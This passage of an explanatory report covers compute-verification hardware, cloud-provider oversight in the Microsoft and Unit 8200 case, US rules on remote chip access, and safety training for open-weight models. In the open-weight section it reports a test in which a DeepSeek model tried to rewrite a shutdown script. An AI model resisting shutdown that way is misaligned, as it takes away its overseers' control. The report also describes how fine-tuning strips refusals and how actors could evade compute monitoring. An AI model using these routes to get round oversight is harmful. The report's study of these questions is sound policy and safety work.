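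Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. That would avoid the cost of replacing the chips, which Baker and colleagues calculate at about $120 billion for four million H100s. But chips exchange data with their memory and with each other at terabytes per second. A tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in a second or less, so the processor would have to analyse the traffic immediately or keep only a sample. Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the AI chip down.

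A guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to run a training job above a certain size. It would then contain a kill switch, like the licences to operate discussed earlier. FlexHEG's designers have suggested requiring several governments to approve certain actions. They also came to doubt their original idea of fully automatic on-device checks, partly because countries would see these as violating their sovereignty.

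### What is ready

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy gives each of the twenty controls one of four ratings and splits some controls that exist in both simple and advanced forms.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or commercial system exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, customer checks, attestation with today's commercial features |
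| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip counting of operations for regulators, attestation of whole workloads, proof of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that need several governments' signatures to start |

The deployable controls observe a workload only from outside, if at all. Classifiers using signs such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but the users had no reason to disguise it. Most of the controls that could support a treaty between rivals still need research.

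Some of these ratings may be too pessimistic. Ansari worked from published literature, chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, and missed Nvidia's rack-wide system. The H100 also has counters for the operations it performs, but its designers meant them for debugging and software can access them, so a regulator could not rely on them if the chip's owner were dishonest.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them. A programme that began when the taxonomy appeared would finish between late 2031 and 2034. The United States and its allies might have less influence over chip production by then, because China is building its own chip industry.

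### Physical security

Confidential computing protects a tenant from other tenants and from the cloud provider's software, but a regulator has to worry about the chips' owner, who keeps them in a locked building and has as much time as needed to attack them. People with physical access have defeated attestation before. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

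The chip industry's security record gives little reason for confidence. Hardware-security experts told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. Chip makers can fix some flaws with a software update, but flaws in the hardware usually remain until the chip is replaced.

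The threat to these chips depends on who is cheating. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look for software weaknesses, which secure boot and signed firmware can largely address. Better-funded groups could attack individual chips, and a state with a specialised laboratory could probably break any chip it chose. But it would have to repeat the work for each chip, which is implausible for thousands of them. The greater danger from a state is a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture, because every chip in the series would then have it.

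For this reason Ansari recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras in a similar way. Chip inspectors would open a random sample of enclosures and treat a broken seal as a violation.

Someone other than the owner has to do this guarding. The chip maker supplies the key but doesn't control the building. The data-centre operator does, but may be the party under inspection. No firm in the supply chain is well placed to do it, which leaves a government or an international body.

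### Undeclared chips and hidden work

Certificates cover only the chips that produce them. A developer could train a forbidden model on smuggled chips, chips that predate the scheme or another country's chips, while every declared data centre passed inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the weakest part of any system. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a false log and a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, the cheat will build one, so the real detection rate is about 20%.

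Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. Few factories can make advanced chips, whereas a developer could split a training run among many small sites. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Location checks could help track declared chips after they leave the factory, but they would miss chips that nobody registered.

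Developers could also do secret work on declared chips. If inspectors don't trust the chips' own records, they can look for hidden training with power meters, because training makes large numbers of chips speed up and pause together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to find training in a data centre whose operator claims it is doing only inference. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Most attempts to conceal the training failed, and those that made detection harder also slowed the training or made the model learn less efficiently.

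Those detection rates apply to five-minute periods, but a training run lasts for days or months. If the periods were independent, even a method with a 1% chance of detecting training in each one would have about a 94% chance of detecting it over the 288 periods in a day. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A 1% false-alarm rate would give a compliant data centre about a 94% chance of at least one alarm on any given day, and some legitimate workloads resemble training. Inspectors would therefore need a very low false-alarm rate or a rule that ignores isolated alarms.

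Inspectors can also place sensors much closer to the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current an Nvidia H200 draws, including some in which training was hidden among ordinary requests. This could give inspectors a more detailed signal, but they would have to install and protect many more sensors.

### Proof that a test took place

If all of this works, a chip could sign a certificate stating that a model with a certain hash passed a named evaluation. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so an inspector could tell whether the model that users receive is the one that passed. At present a regulator generally has to take the developer's word for this.

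But the certificate can't show that the evaluation was good. A model might fail to give instructions for making a pathogen when asked directly in the test, but succeed after a user rephrases the question or an application developer connects the model to a search engine. The chip would sign the same certificate even if the test missed this ability. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluations is at an early stage, and that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems.

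A certified limit on computing has a similar weakness, because a highly capable model can still fall below the threshold. Baker and colleagues leave others to decide which technical rules would reduce the danger, and suggest that policymakers review any threshold periodically.

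## What a cloud provider can see: Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Cloud providers already hold cruder versions of the records that researchers want chips to produce. They know who rents their machines, how many each customer rents and for how long, and they can cut a customer off. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military, seven weeks after journalists reported what the military was storing on Microsoft's servers.

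### Intercepted calls on Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit. In 2022 it reportedly began storing intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit had concluded that its own infrastructure could not handle the calls of an entire population, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

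Microsoft's employees and outside critics were already asking about its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 the company announced the result of a first review, for which it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). It had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service. Microsoft acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on clouds that other companies run.

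On 6 August the Guardian reported on the phone-call archive in a joint investigation with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. That is enough space for about 400 million hours of speech at ordinary telephone quality, though the figure isn't limited to calls.

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using Azure for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, the company opened a formal review supervised by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

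Smith, the company's president, announced interim findings to employees on 25 September. According to his *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the reviewers read Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including their storage and AI services.

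Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The obstacle he describes is Microsoft's promise not to open customers' content in this kind of investigation. If the unit had also encrypted the files with its own keys, breaking that promise would not have let Microsoft read them.

Both reviews relied on Microsoft's own staff and records, but the second found evidence that the first had not. The second review started from a precise allegation that named a unit, a country and a type of data. A large bill for storage in the Netherlands looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know what the files contain, so the billing records could support the allegation but probably would not have led anyone to it.

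Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying that Unit 8200 had expected the move and backed up the data before it lost access. The officials had a reason to play down the damage, but their claim is plausible. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's article and the cut-off. Copying all 11,500 terabytes in that time would require a steady 21 gigabits per second, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link could do it in 11 days.

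So Microsoft could enforce a ban on hosting this surveillance programme on Azure, but it could not end the programme, which is presumably what the Palestinians whose calls were in the archive cared about more.

### What a provider has on file

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what cloud providers know about their customers. It proposes that providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks help governments fight money laundering. Airlines play a similar role when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some passengers.

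Every provider has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Many collect much more to allocate machines, find faults and prove they delivered the promised service. The customer's code and data are on the same machines, but providers normally do not access them. Heim and colleagues rated several checks by whether a provider could carry them out with 2024 technology, and the Unit 8200 case fits their scheme closely.

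| Check or action | What the provider needs | Feasible in 2024? | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Account, payment and company records | Likely, for large customers | Microsoft knew its customer |
| Identify the type of job | Power, network and chip activity | Likely, for large training and inference jobs | Little help |
| Count the computing used | Chips, hours and how busy the chips were | Yes | Microsoft had similar figures for storage |
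| Check the code or data | The customer's content | Not without opening it | The fact in dispute |
| Cut off an account | Control of the machines | Yes, and already common | Microsoft did this |
| Block one model but not the rest | The customer's content | Not without opening it | Microsoft disabled whole subscriptions |

Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove facts about its code and data without showing the provider the code or data. But this requires the customer's cooperation, which an intelligence agency with something to hide would not give.

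The ratings apply to customers who rent machines and run their own software. Microsoft also sold the ministry ready-made AI services, including translation. With these services, the customer's text passes through the provider's software, so the provider has some of the powers of a model developer and could in principle filter requests. It would still have to decide which requests to filter, and an intercepted call may contain the same words as a tourist's question.

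Providers habitually leave customers' content alone, with one well-established exception for child sexual abuse material. Heim and colleagues note that laws oblige providers to detect and report it. A provider can find known images by comparing each file's hash with a list, so no employee has to browse customers' pictures. No such list exists for intercepted phone calls. To establish that a recording came from mass surveillance, somebody would have to listen to it and find out how the unit obtained it, which would further intrude on the people recorded.

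### Telling training from other work

A rule about large training runs is much better suited to a provider's records, because it doesn't depend on what the data mean. But the provider first has to establish that a job is training, because a company that answers questions from millions of users may occupy just as many chips for just as long.

The two kinds of work leave different traces. Ansari describes classifiers that combine cluster-wide signals, such as power consumption and network traffic, with signals from each machine, such as processor core and memory use. The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from classifiers built on data such as a public MIT dataset of computing records, and it covers ten model designs. Another possible signal is the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, an operation that AI software performs constantly.

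Accuracy falls when a customer splits training across several providers, and Ansari found no systematic test against customers who disguise their work. The data-centre power study discussed in the previous section did test disguised work, but its method needs far more detailed readings than billing requires.

A coarse power meter is much less useful for identifying AI training. Training BLOOM, a large open language model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, and a climate simulation can draw that much just as steadily.

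Even a perfect classifier would not have helped Microsoft much with Unit 8200, because software that translates intercepted calls uses the chips in the same way as software that translates customer complaints.

### Counting the operations

Once the provider knows that a job is training, it can estimate the size of the run. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, roughly the figure for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and the training run achieves 40% of that. Thirty days is about 2.59 million seconds, so the total is

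10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is just over the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

The provider knows the exact number of chips and hours but has to estimate the 40%. In this example, an estimate of 30% would put the total at 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the threshold, and an estimate of 50% would put it at 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above it. Logs of chip activity can narrow the range of estimates.

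The provider could also ask the customer for a declaration and compare it with the logs. Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer who claims to have trained several small models instead of one large one. The total computation is the same in both cases, so the provider would have to look at how the work was divided among the machines. They suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. A provider could refuse to start a very large job until the developer proves it has notified the government.

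All of this assumes that one provider sees the whole run. If the customer rents 5,000 chips from each of two providers, each counts about 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and neither has anything to report.

Ansari describes a partial remedy proposed by Egan and Heim. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without access to code or data. With the chips in this example, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours. Half of the run takes 3.6 million, so a warning at half the threshold would just catch a customer who split the run evenly between two providers, but would miss one who split it evenly among three.

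| Providers | Chips rented from each | Operations each provider counts | Over the threshold? | Warning at half the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | Yes |
| 3 | About 3,300 | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |

A lower warning level would catch the three-way split too, but it would also flag more customers whose runs really are that small.

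In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large system required all the chips to be in one place. That made it difficult to split a run between two providers, because the chips in both halves have to exchange updates constantly. Training across distant sites has improved since then, but a customer who wants to hide the size of a run doesn't need it. The customer can rent 10,000 chips from the first provider for 15 days, then copy the weights to the second provider and continue training there for another 15. Each provider again sees half the run, and the two sets of chips never have to exchange updates.

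A central office therefore has to collect the figures from all providers and add them up. Heim and colleagues recommend standard reports for this. They would also include companies that own their data centres, so that a technology giant could not avoid the rule by calling its training internal use. The totals are accurate only if every provider records the same customer under the same name, which requires knowing who owns whom. Otherwise, a developer could rent through two subsidiaries, or through a reseller, and the central office would see two medium-sized customers.

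### Customer checks

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement that providers report any foreign customer that trained a highly capable model. In 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

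Heim and colleagues thought the proposal covered too few customers. They wanted checks on domestic customers too, at least those who rent enough computing to train a frontier model, because an American company can also train a dangerous model. In the version Ansari describes, the provider would ask who ultimately owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the computing for.

Checking the customer's identity and asking about its purpose would not have exposed the phone-call archive. Microsoft knew that its customer was the Israel Ministry of Defense, with which it had a standard commercial contract. The ministry would have passed any identity check, and asking about purpose helps only if the customer answers truthfully. Identity checks are most useful for enforcing rules about identity, such as "no Chinese company may use these chips".

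Until recently, American export rules did not cover rented chips. BIS, which enforces those rules, concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. As a result, a data centre abroad could rent chips to customers in places where selling the same chips would have required a licence (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

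Congress tried to change this with the Remote Access Security Act. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) noted that the 2018 export-control law does not explicitly address remote access. The House passed its version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

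The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but only where the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licences and impose penalties. Because the Act covers negligence, a cloud provider that never asked who its customer was could be in breach.

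After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). IAPS supports the idea but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

Meanwhile BIS had begun to attach customer checks to chip sales. Its rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) covers licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. The buyer must use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The applicant must also list remote users who are in, or whose parent company is in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

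### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a much broader rule, which took effect three days later without prior public comment. It relied on the 2018 law and did not wait for the Senate. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.)

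The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to data centres "wherever located" if the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre in Norway therefore falls under the rule as much as one in Malaysia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes restrictions on data centres in the embargoed countries.

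Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will supply such customers with a "significant" amount of computing. Chip exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after it has bought the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

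A second part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if the seller reports the shipment.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The chip in the earlier example performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of full speed, 750 chips would need more than a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The rule therefore affects customers far smaller than a frontier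 developer.

It is also easier to apply than a limit on training runs, because it depends on how much capacity the customer has. The operator can read that number off the rental contract and doesn't have to estimate how much work the chips do.

But BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. An operator whose Chinese customer claims the exemption again faces the harder problem of knowing whether the chips are ranking videos or training a language model. Recommender systems are also AI models, trained and run on the same kinds of chip, so a classifier that recognises training would not be enough to distinguish them from language models.

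The rule only partly addresses splitting. It counts data centres as one if they share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 chips from each of 15 unconnected operators, 10,500 in total, and apparently stay under the threshold at each one. It would struggle to use those chips for a single training run, but could easily use them to serve a finished model.

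The licence requirement also seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, such as those in a Virginia data centre, because it applies to exports and to transfers abroad. The House bill would give BIS power over access to chips wherever they are.

In practice, BIS is using its control over chip sales to obtain facts that only cloud providers have. It can't inspect a data centre in Malaysia at will, but the operator wants next year's chips, and the seller can't safely deliver them without asking who the operator's customers are. This helps explain why Nvidia has begun to request customer lists. But the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, so it is only as reliable as those lists.

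### Privacy and the freedom to leave

Heim and colleagues expected closer monitoring to do little harm to privacy, because only a few large corporations train frontier models and data-protection law mainly protects individuals. Providers would keep most records to themselves and hand them over only when the law required it, while governments would mostly receive anonymous totals. This seems right for counting chips and hours. A developer may not want its rivals to know how much it is training, but nobody's private life is involved.

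The argument is much weaker for content. Hospitals, law firms and newspapers use the same clouds as Unit 8200 and rely on the same promise that the provider won't look. If Microsoft opened files whenever someone made a serious accusation, it could investigate the next surveillance programme properly. But it would also have to respond to accusations against journalists and opposition parties, including accusations made by governments. In the Unit 8200 case, the promise protected an intelligence agency's privacy and harmed the people it was recording, but abandoning the promise to catch such cases would take an important protection away from every customer.

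Berger worries more about who makes the decision. Unit 8200 failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and was then under pressure to collect more intelligence. Courts in most democracies tend to defer to the government on national security. Berger therefore sees a use for an outside party that can refuse to take part. But nobody elected Microsoft, and it is unclear where its responsibility would stop. If it objects to the surveillance itself, and not only to hosting it, the same objection might apply to supplying an intelligence officer with Excel.

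Customers can respond by leaving. Berger expects security agencies to avoid private providers, particularly foreign ones, if sudden cut-offs become common. Heim and colleagues see a similar risk for their own scheme, because AI developers could move to countries with looser rules and foreign governments could avoid American clouds. They conclude that the scheme would need broad international support.

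How effectively a provider can stop a customer by refusing service depends on what the customer needs. Many companies sell storage, and a state can build its own. Ten thousand advanced chips in one place are much harder to find, so refusing to train a model is more effective than refusing to store recordings. Refusal is also more effective if all providers act together, for example by sharing a list of excluded customers. But a shared list would spread one company's mistaken judgement to all the others. Microsoft cleared the ministry in May and cut it off in September, so at least one of its judgements was probably wrong.

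The freedom to change provider also protects ordinary customers from high prices and arbitrary decisions, and a rule that held their data in place during an investigation would limit that freedom. Berger suggests, more modestly, that companies publish in advance which uses they will not support. He also raises the possibility that governments could oversee such cut-offs, but warns that this could lead to hasty restrictions on the companies. Clear terms would at least let customers know what to expect, but they might also persuade an agency like Unit 8200 to keep its recordings on its own servers from the start, where Microsoft cannot see them.

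## Safety training in models whose weights are public

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the power Microsoft used against Unit 8200, because it has no account to close or server to switch off for people who run their own copies. Any safety behavior it wants those copies to keep has to be in the weights at release.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous collection of text. It picks up nearly all its knowledge at this stage, including knowledge nobody set out to teach it.

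Training-time alignment mostly happens in post-training, the second stage. The developer gives the model examples of good answers and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. Then the model writes its own answers, people or another model score them, and the developer adjusts the weights again to favour the kinds that scored well.

Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that it is likely to refuse requests similar to those it was trained to refuse. It doesn't add a rule that forbids a subject, so an unusual phrasing can be enough to change the answer.

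The training also has to teach the model when to help. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an analyst at a defence agency who asks for a summary of public reports on an accident at a chemical plant and then, supposedly for a training exercise, asks how to cause one. The two requests share much of their vocabulary. Scale AI, which adapts models for companies and governments, therefore tests each model on pairs of similar requests, one to decline and one to complete (*Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready*, 2026), so a model that refused everything would fail half the test.

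### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses to explain something and a model that lacks the knowledge to explain it may look the same to a user. The difference matters once the weights are public, because further training can remove refusals, and the knowledge from pretraining is still there. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) makes the same point about output filters and classifiers, which restrict a model's output but leave its abilities intact.

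Classifiers have a further weakness here because they run on the developer's servers and don't come with the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The model tried to rewrite a shutdown script in 40% of cases without the company's filters and 12% with them. People who download DeepSeek's weights have to supply their own filters.

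Researchers have also tried to erase knowledge after pretraining, a technique called unlearning, but the knowledge usually comes back after a little more training. Many now think it is better to keep the model from learning it in the first place. A later user can't reactivate a capability the model never had, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, although the user may still be able to teach it to the model.

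### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The team, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using all of the text for some models and a filtered version for others.

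The researchers listed technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, but the strictest version of the filter removed everything flagged. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics. A model could score 46% on the standard test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects, common sense and reading did not visibly drop.

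The team then tried to teach the missing biology to the finished models. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly broke the defence added after pretraining. A software firm that fine-tunes a model to discuss phone bills could unknowingly destroy that kind of defence.

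Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that each came with the abstract of a scientific paper containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine can therefore use facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search engine without the model, though the model may make the results much easier to understand.

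Three hundred million tokens is also only about 0.06% of the models' training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable data were available. The data are probably the main obstacle. The comparatively harmless material used in *Deep Ignorance* came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous collection would take rarer expertise to assemble. Filtering is therefore a real barrier to an amateur but a much lower one to a state laboratory that already has the experts.

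Filtering training data also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents, which a filter can find, but don't need any particular document to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

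### Experiments in 2026

Removing whole documents from training data is crude because a harmless article can contain a dangerous paragraph. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute; with document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, though the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger than any in the experiment.

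Rathi and Radford also found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the common worry that a model has to know a subject to recognise which questions to refuse.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every fifty steps of pretraining, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. A model of about one billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many tokens, but still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

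It is also far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting tokens when their model predicted medical papers as accurately as an unfiltered model of the same size did, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. Such differences make it hard to compare claims about how long a filter lasts.

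The least encouraging result comes from specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at AISI, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at others. Retraining on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 in chip time. Some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). That justification looks weak for protein models, because the missing material is catalogued sequences rather than explanations an expert has to write.

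| Study | Subject removed | Largest model | How well the removal lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | Withstood about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | About ten times longer than unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens to undo, or 0.10 million with filtering alone |
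| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | At most about $80 in chip time to undo |

Filtering also denies knowledge to people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. Roland and colleagues propose storing each sensitive subject in a separate module of the network during pretraining. A developer could delete the virology module before releasing the weights and keep the full model on its own servers for approved customers. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and one training run replaced five. But the researchers retrained the models on only about half a million tokens to test whether the knowledge would return, and they expect a more determined effort to recover part of it.

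*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) takes the opposite approach: it leaves hazardous sentences in the training data, puts a marker in front of them and teaches the model to refuse questions about them. Hazardous and harmless science share so many words and concepts that it is hard to remove the hazardous material without damaging the rest. Marking preserves more of the useful science, but a released model would still contain the hazardous knowledge.

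Another objection is political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that developers can use the same filters to remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Users can at least tell from a refusal that the developer is withholding something, but they get no such sign from a model that never learned about a massacre.

### What developers check before release

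Until release, the developer has the only copy of the weights and can test the model in any way it likes. A realistic test has to assume that somebody will undo the safety training. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described such a test of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and at biology, where it had access to a web browser. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "high" level of biological risk.

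Thinking Machines, an American developer, did a similar study of its model Inkling and also had four outside organisations test it. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add much to the risk from existing open-weight models (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026).

DeepSeek made this kind of comparison company policy on 3 December 2026. It now approves weights separately from its online service and tests them without the service's filters in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. A model that is weaker in an area than the strongest open-weight model needs only the standard checks. If it matches or beats that model, its release requires extra safeguards and an ethics committee's approval. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will release it only after an analysis shows a sufficient margin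 below the company's red lines, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee's members come mainly from DeepSeek's teams, and ChinaTechNews notes that the policy sets no numerical limits and doesn't commit the company to publishing its full analyses.

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model weaker than those already available would protect almost nobody. But whenever one developer publishes a stronger model, the threshold rises for all the others, so the total risk can grow substantially over many releases without any single release looking dangerous.

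Developers disclose much less about filtering. Maiwald and colleagues list Llama 3 and Gemma among the language models whose developers use it, and Evo 2 and ESM3-open among the biological models. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had evaluated the result. Thinking Machines still calls it an open research question whether choosing the data differently can reduce dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can at least download an open-weight model and test it more freely than a closed one.

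### Who can act after release

After releasing a model's weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that turned out to be able to generate child sexual abuse material. It was withdrawn only later, and copies still circulate.

Other firms therefore have to do much of the work of preventing misuse. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the software-hosting site GitHub, gives the example of fake sexual images of real people. The model developer can screen its training data, and firms that adapt the model can add content filters. Hosting sites can remove models made to produce such images. Application developers can detect the images and let users report them, and social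 networks can limit their spread.

Hugging Face, a hosting site where developers share models, had more than two million public models by 2025. The operator of a hosting site can check who uploads a model, how they describe it and what others complain about. It can delete the model, hide it from searches or suspend the account. Partnership on AI points out that these measures work better against people who upload models than against people who download them, because enforcement relies on user accounts. The operator can't observe how people use a downloaded copy. If it also runs models for users online, it can monitor their requests much as the developer of a closed model can.

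A hosting site could review every model before publication, but developers upload new versions constantly, and the review might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. The review would also depend heavily on the uploader's description, so reviewers could easily find a model advertised as a tool for making fake nudes but miss one whose description doesn't mention that use.

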